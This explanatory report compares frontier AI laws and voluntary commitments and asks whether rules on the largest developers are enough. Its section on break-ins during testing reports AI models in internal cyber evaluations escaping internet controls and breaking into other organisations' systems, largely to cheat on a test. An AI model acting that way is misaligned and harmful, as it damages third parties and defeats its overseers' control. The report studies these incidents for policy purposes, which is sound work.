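# Regulating the largest AI developers: what it leaves out and what other safety measures could add

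## Whom today's frontier AI rules cover

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and voluntary commitments that govern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. A general-purpose model learns from a very broad body of data and can write, program, analyse or plan without separate training for each task. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at this small group of developers, and in September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The main concern is very large harm from a biological attack planned with a model's help, a destructive cyberattack, or loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot easily stop.

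Many other people and organizations handle a model between its developer and its users, and most of these rules do not cover them.

### From training run to user

To train a frontier model, a developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips, often from a cloud company, and runs them for weeks or months. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer's own staff usually get the model first and use it to write code or run experiments. Some of the dangers that worry lawmakers exist even before release, since the model can misbehave inside the company and a thief can copy its weights.

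The developer can then keep the model closed, which means holding the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer has none of these powers over that copy.

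A company that runs a model for others is called a host, or inference provider. The host of a closed model is either its developer or a cloud company under contract to the developer. Any firm with suitable servers can host an open-weight model, and a user with enough hardware can run one without a host. Another firm may also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves.

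The deployer comes next. This is an organisation that offers or uses a product built on the model, such as a bank with a customer assistant or a start-up that sells a tutoring service. The deployer writes the model's standing instructions, decides which data and tools the model can reach, and chooses who may use it. The user comes last. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does when it trains a model, runs it on its own servers and puts it into its own search engine.

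### Models, uses and entities

Every rule needs a trigger, a measurable condition that determines which companies or models it covers. Lawmakers can choose from three broad kinds of trigger.

Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model, such as the amount of computing used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that threshold in a little under twelve days. They would take about 116 days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold used in American laws.

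Use-based regulation sets duties according to what people do with AI. The AI Act also includes rules of this kind for "high-risk" systems. Once they take effect, a company that sells software for sorting job applicants will have duties because of what the software is used for, regardless of the size of the underlying model.

Entity-based regulation covers developers based on characteristics of the company, such as its revenue. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, on the reasoning that such firms can afford them. In practice, legislatures combine entity-based tests with other kinds, and California applies its revenue test only to companies that have crossed a computing threshold. One reason for adding a second test is that computing thresholds can miss capable models and catch harmless ones.

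### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

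Frontier developers of any size have three main duties. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

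Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it guards unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. They send summaries of the internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

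The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Fraud, bias and ordinary product failures fall outside the definition unless they reach that scale and take one of those forms.

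The law leaves companies to decide much of what they must do. A large developer must follow its own framework, but the statute sets no limit on the risk a framework can allow. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but owes nothing under that clause.

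The list of reportable incidents is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would not count as loss of control, though it might qualify under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 responded to a similar case, an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order gave an expert group two months to recommend changes, including a wider definition of incidents, a verified emergency shutoff for frontier models, and independent auditors stationed inside the laboratories. Newsom had signed two laws on AI auditors nine days earlier. They regulate the auditors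 but do not require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and then negotiated an amendment that brought it closer to California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the changes included adopting California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York still requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a new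 office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent third party to audit the developer's compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the law's distinctive feature. The other requirements follow the pattern of the other two states. Large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The law begins to apply on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. The revenue threshold is $500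 million, and the penalties are $1 million and $3 million, as in New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

What happens to the other actors in the chain? New York's lawmakers answered directly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, deploy, license or host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. California reaches much the same result through its definitions. A person counts as a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, the threshold amount of computing power on the model, so a firm that downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of that amount appears to stay outside. (The statute's verb "deploy" can mislead here. It means making a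 frontier model available to others, which is normally the developer's act, and has little to do with deployers in the sense of the bank or the tutoring start-up.)

California chose this scope after considering a broader one. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In CSIS's reading, the most demanding approaches have failed across the states, while modest ones that mirror what leading companies already do have become law.

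### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the European market, wherever it is based. Providers must document their models and give information to the firms that build on them, unless a model is released under a free and open-source licence and poses no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Publishing the weights does not exempt them from any of these duties. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below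 that threshold.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show this some other way. For breaches of the general-purpose AI rules, the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine grows with the company, unlike the American penalties.

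CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current American state law, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to post their reports online, whereas the comparable European disclosures go to regulators, so the public learns less from them. The two regimes differ less in how they treat hosts and deployers. Like California's law, the general-purpose chapter of the AI Act applies to whoever provides the model, and the Act regulates deployers mainly through its use-based rules.

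### Washington: an order, an accord and a bill

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government review of such models before release. This led to an executive order on 2 June 2026. Its main instruction, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

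This trigger is also model-based, but it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. It creates no compulsory duty. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and that the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Outsiders also cannot tell which models qualify. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported in August that the White House would share the details only with a select group of companies. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* of 9 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking for the framework to be published.

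The federal government does have compulsory powers it can use against a frontier developer, and it used one ten days after the order. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked access to Mythos and its sister model Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute critical of the administration, calls that use of export controls unprecedented. The directive covered only two models from one company and created no ongoing duties for the industry.

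The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that each of them promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
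2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

Three of the accord's four layers are internal to the company, and the fourth is an auditor the company hires. The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The accord is not legally enforceable,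 and President Trump fairly described it as morally binding.

The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the same White House meeting as the accord's signatories but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies run large cloud services that host other firms' models, so the accord does not bind two of the most important hosts.

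The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would turn much of this into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which carries the duties of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
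- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It would publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would retain a government-licensed verification organisation to assess, continuously, whether its safeguards are adequate.

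The spending test changes which developers count as large. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold, earned $300 million last year and spent $2 billion on development would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill. California would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, which does not have to publish a framework.

Unlike any state law, the bill also sets a standard for the outcome, under which the verification organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 90 days at a time. Disobeying a suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident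 reporting, though they could still regulate deployers and users.

The bill has not become law. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) had relayed news that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, so a later bill may look quite different.

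The table sets the rules side by side as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Actors covered | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Developers | Transparency reports, incident reports; published framework if large | Binding since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Developers | As California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
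| Illinois Safety Measures Act | Frontier developer with $500 million revenue | Developers | Published framework, incident reports, annual independent audit from 2028 | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Providers of models | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Binding; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. Code of Practice voluntary |
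| US order of 2 June 2026 | Score on classified cyber tests | Developers that opt in | Government access before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Signature | Six companies | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Developers in three tiers | Reports, framework, audit, continuous verification, emergency orders | Bill only |

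### Necessary and sufficient

Nearly every entry in the column for actors covered is a developer, although the right-hand columns differ a good deal. Defenders and critics of this design often seem to be answering different questions, because whether frontier developers need rules is separate from whether those rules are enough.

Whether developer rules are necessary or sufficient depends on the particular risk and how much of it a society is prepared to accept. The rules are necessary if no combination of other measures could reduce the risk to the accepted level without them. They are sufficient if they could reduce it to that level with no further measures specific to AI, given existing criminal law, policing and public health services. Rules could be necessary and still leave too much risk in place, or they could be sufficient even though some other set of measures would have worked equally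 well. Rules that are neither necessary nor sufficient may still be worth having if they reduce a risk more cheaply than the alternatives do.

A serious attack using a model from a company that no rule covers would show that the rules were not sufficient to prevent that kind of attack, but not whether they were necessary. If a developer's safeguards stopped an attacker, that would show that safeguards help, but it wouldn't establish that the rules are either necessary or sufficient.

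Whether regulating the largest developers is enough has to be judged one risk at a time, because different risks arise at different points between developer and user. A model that evades its overseers during internal testing has not yet reached any host, deployer or outside user. Someone who searches for software flaws with a downloaded open-weight model may never use a server that a frontier developer controls. Much fraud needs no frontier model. The answer for one risk does not apply to the others, and it may not hold for long, since a capability that only three companies have this year may be available for download next year.

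In SB 53, according to the text AGORA reproduces, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The legislature did not specify how to recognise that time, or for which risks it would come first.

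## The argument for placing rules on the largest developers

The case for concentrating on a few large developers is older than the laws that follow it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made it when the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Their 24 authors came mostly from universities and policy institutes, but some worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, gave the argument its fullest form two years later, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Taken together, the two papers rest on five premises:

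1. The gravest new risks appear first in the most capable models.
2. Some of these risks arise during training or internal use, before any customer is involved.
3. Few firms can build such models.
4. Those firms hold the relevant information and can bear the cost of rules.
5. Regulators have little capacity to spare.

Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to start with the largest developers. Regulating only them requires the further assumption that the dangers stay where they first appear, which neither paper makes. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be "one part of a broader policy portfolio", and Ball and Ramakrishnan left room for other laws on particular uses of AI.

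### Where dangerous capabilities first appear

Developers cannot fully predict what a new frontier model will be able to do. A general-purpose model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as its developer adds data and computing power, but Anderljung and colleagues describe particular skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, that have sometimes improved abruptly. Some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. If they are, an unexpected ability in biology or hacking would probably appear first in the newest and largest models, and a regulator who waited for evidence of harm would act too late. Rules for particular sectors would not help much, because regulators can easily find hospitals and power companies but not criminals who use chatbots.

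Narrower or weaker models can also pose risks. One research group used a drug-discovery system, much narrower than a frontier model, to search for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues mention this case but leave specialised systems to other laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps dangerous biological data out of its strongest model but also has a weaker model trained on such data. The two models might be dangerous together even if neither is especially dangerous alone.

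Capabilities can also emerge after release. Users discovered, for example, that asking a language model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Testing before release can therefore find many dangerous capabilities early, but not all of them.

The premise also concerns only which models have a capability first. An attacker needs only a model that is good enough and poorly guarded, so the danger of misuse may be greatest some time after the capability first appears. Loss of control, by contrast, can happen before a model is released.

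### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. No one had told the models to attack another company, and they did so largely to try to cheat on the test.

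The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, a mistake in an outside partner's test environment gave the model internet access, although it had been told it had none. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes that incident to a misconfiguration by the same testing partner and questions whether Meta's internal safeguards are adequate.

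These incidents are good evidence that some risks arise before any customer is involved. All of them occurred in the companies' own evaluations, so neither a rule for deployers nor a rule that took effect only at public release would have covered them. Anthropic found that the safeguards it ships with a released model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so its customers were using better-protected models than its testers were.

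Duties on developers can also reach their contractors, because the developer chooses its testing partners and sets the terms. Anthropic, for example, now makes partners meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

The incidents provide less evidence about catastrophe. The companies describe stolen credentials and data, which is far less harm than California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. Anthropic also reports that its models pursued nothing beyond the exercise they were given and did not try to hide what they had done.

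The incidents also don't show that a legal duty would have prevented the break-ins. California's law already required large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use. The incidents support having some rules for internal testing, but they don't show that the current rules are strong enough.

### Few firms, with money and information

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted between five and ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. A regulator could manage that many firms, provided they are within its reach. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since published the weights of Kimi K3, which trails only the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Are open-weight AI models like Kimi available for anyone to use?*. Most people cannot run the model, the article notes, because its 2.8 trillion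 parameters require so much computing power. Even so, far more organisations can afford to run such a model than to train one, so the premise that there are few enough firms to regulate is sound for training but much weaker for use.

The premise about cost is easier to defend. Suppose complying with a set of rules costs $10 million a year. A company with a $1 billion research budget would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with a $50 million budget would spend 20%. This is a reason to exempt the start-up if it poses no more risk than the larger company, but it doesn't show that the rules reduce risk.

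Frontier developers have information that others lack. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most AI research happens inside frontier developers, so outsiders struggle to judge how fast it is moving (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

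But a company can hold records without knowing what is in them. An OpenAI team saw early signs of the models' behaviour in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity.

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

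Outside reviewers have also found problems with companies' formal assessments. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The fact that developers have the information is therefore a better reason to let outsiders examine it than to ask companies to publish their own conclusions.

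The last premise, argued by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that governments have few people with the necessary technical skill, and that each additional company a law covers spreads those people more thinly. Use-based rules would make this shortage much worse because they would apply to a vast number of ordinary businesses.

A second METR study gives an idea of how much work serious oversight involves. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, mainly to establish whether the company's progress was accelerating and why, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A regulator with one such team would need about 66 weeks to do the same at all six signatories of the White House accord, and by then its first findings would be over a year old. Scarce expertise is a good reason to concentrate on a few firms, though even those may be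 more than an agency can handle.

### Why training compute makes a poor trigger

A law that covers only a few firms needs a way to identify them. The state and European laws rely at least partly on training compute, the amount of computing used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a mistake because training compute was always a rough proxy for danger and is becoming a worse one. They don't object to proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time.

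Part of the problem is that models now do much of their computing when someone uses them, and a count of training operations leaves this out. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering it. It does better on many tasks when it has longer to think. Its position relative to the threshold would be the same whether a customer gave it a few seconds per problem or hours.

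Small models have also become very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and a few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think neither small model is likely to have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. California currently requires a transparency report for each new model above 10²⁶ operations, so a large developer that releases a small but highly capable model appears not to have to publish one. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on a single task, and there's no good reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model.

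Whether the law applies can also depend on which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its final training run, 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data with a different model, and 1 × 10²⁵ on a run that failed. The law applies if all of these count, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but not if only the final run counts.

Other cases are even harder. If a model goes on learning after release, all of its use might count as training. If an AI system above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it, a legislature has to decide whether the rules also cover the successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states will answer these questions differently, that developers near the threshold will arrange their training to stay under it, and that regulators will waste scarce time checking the calculations.

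A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. To limit this, California's SB 1047 included a second test, that a model's training compute also cost at least $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous capabilities themselves triggered the rules, developers would have a reason not to look for them or not to disclose them, at a time when the public relies on developers to do both. The White House order of June 2026 does use a capability score. Government agencies design the tests, so a developer has less control over the result, but it can still decline to take part.

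The criticisms are persuasive against using compute as the only test, but less so against using it as a first filter. Before training begins, a developer usually knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it learns what the model can do only during or after training. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute as an initial way to identify frontier models for similar reasons, and expected lawmakers to refine it with other measures later.

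### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could equally use spending on compute alone or combine several tests. Spending is an attractive test because it changes more slowly than the technology and legislators without technical training can understand it. A high enough threshold also exempts start-ups.

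Proponents of placing rules on the largest AI developers compare them with banks. It makes sense to regulate drugs one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory generally does not make that drug more dangerous. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole institution because its products can become risky overnight if it starts managing itself badly. The safety of a frontier developer's models similarly depends on how the developer monitors them, who has access to them and what other systems it connects them to.

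The comparison works well for closed models. An open-weight model, once people have downloaded it, is closer to the drug.

Supervising the company also covers risks that have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, neglect to vet its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous project. Company-level supervision also avoids arguments over what counts as a "new" model, because a company could report at regular intervals on any major capability or dangerous tendency found in its systems, and report separately before a decision likely to increase the risk substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be, and describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations undergo.

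One objection is that a company could avoid the rules by splitting itself up. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all fall below a $1 billion threshold, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with such evasion. Banking law has tests for whether companies are under common control, labour law has tests for whether they operate as a single enterprise, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt to hide a frontier developer would also be easy to notice because there are so few of them. This seems right, and California already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates towards its threshold.

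Falling costs are a more serious problem. If better algorithms let a company match last year's frontier for $200 million, a spending trigger will miss the company for much the same reason that a compute trigger misses its model. Spending is also hard to measure, because a large technology firm can argue about which salaries and chips belong to "advanced" AI research.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act combined a spending test with a compute threshold. Its lower spending test comes to about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in the sample clause. Ball and Ramakrishnan see such mixed designs as a possible step towards rules based fully on the company, but warn that these designs keep some of the drawbacks of model-based triggers.

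### Automated AI research

The best reason to focus on frontier developers may be that they now use their own models to help build the next ones. If AI systems came to do this work with little human involvement, each generation could speed up the development of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many of them fear it would produce systems no one could control.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a post of 24 November on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the most urgent danger and that it lies with frontier developers. Current open-weight models, on this view, are not intelligent enough to improve themselves and can't work independently for long enough. Smaller companies could not use them for the purpose either, because AI research and training require enormous amounts of computing power. Meanwhile the models inside frontier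 companies are well ahead, and their lead in AI research is probably growing. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models, and so has an interest in the conclusion. The post also calls for a halt to frontier development, which goes much further than the transparency and auditing rules now in force.

In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. It warned that the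 index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

The study shows what happened when Anthropic, which already had vast computing resources, added AI assistance. It provides little evidence about what a company without those resources could achieve, so it doesn't settle whether only the largest developers matter here. For the same reason, METR's confidence that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute doesn't show that compute is less important than danielms thinks.

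Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, while the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. METR gave the polls very little weight. Still, such a gap would be expected if other parts of the work had become the constraint. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that computing power is such a constraint, because AI can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but testing the ideas still takes time on large clusters of chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding.

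The more AI progress depends on computing power, the safer it is to ignore small developers, but the less likely self-improvement is to accelerate rapidly. If clever algorithms can replace computing power, self-improvement could be faster, more dangerous and easier for others to copy. Anthropic seems to take this second possibility seriously. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and McCandlish explained in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that publishing it would risk giving others "a roadmap". A leak of such research could spread the ability to accelerate AI progress even if no model weights leaked, which strengthens the case for rules on how developers guard their algorithms.

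The study also shows how little outsiders can see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written after the 2025 paper, Ball predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors" and argues that it deserves targeted policy. If that prediction is right, regulators will learn about the automation only if rules give them access to the developers or developers choose to let someone in.

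This argument applies to loss of control but not to misuse, because a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers without being able to design its own successor. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* agrees that open-weight models pose a limited threat of an AI takeover as long as closed models stay around six months ahead. But it notes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

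### If dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers might be inadequate in a future where models well behind the frontier could help a wide range of people make biological weapons. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everything behind the frontier. Similar rules for the next group of companies could work while that group was small, but in that future it probably would not stay small for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might achieve little without close cooperation between governments. They most readily endorse a very large investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

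Supporters of frontier rules maintain that the rules would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. Some of these risks would be different in kind, such as a model deceiving its developer during training. Others would be more severe versions of risks that weaker models also pose.

The claim is convincing for the first group, because only the developer can intervene during training, and better public defences would at most limit the damage. It is less certain for the second. A country that could detect and contain an engineered disease quickly enough might reduce that risk to an acceptable level whichever model the attackers had used, and rules for frontier developers would then be useful but not strictly necessary. No country has defences that good, so for now the claim probably holds for biological weapons too.

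## How capabilities spread beyond the regulated companies

The main argument against relying on developer rules is that they may work only briefly. A rule that binds the first developer of a dangerous capability can limit who uses it. But a few months later, another company may release a downloadable model that can do the same thing, and anyone the first developer would have refused can use that model instead. Critics can accept the whole case for frontier rules and still conclude for this reason that the rules are insufficient. The strength of their argument depends on how quickly capabilities spread and whether lawmakers could simply extend the same duties to whoever catches up.

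### How a capability reaches other developers and users

Researchers call this spread diffusion, and its most visible route is open-weight release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 100,000 models that others had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. American firms build on such models too. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its main proprietary model on one from Moonshot AI.

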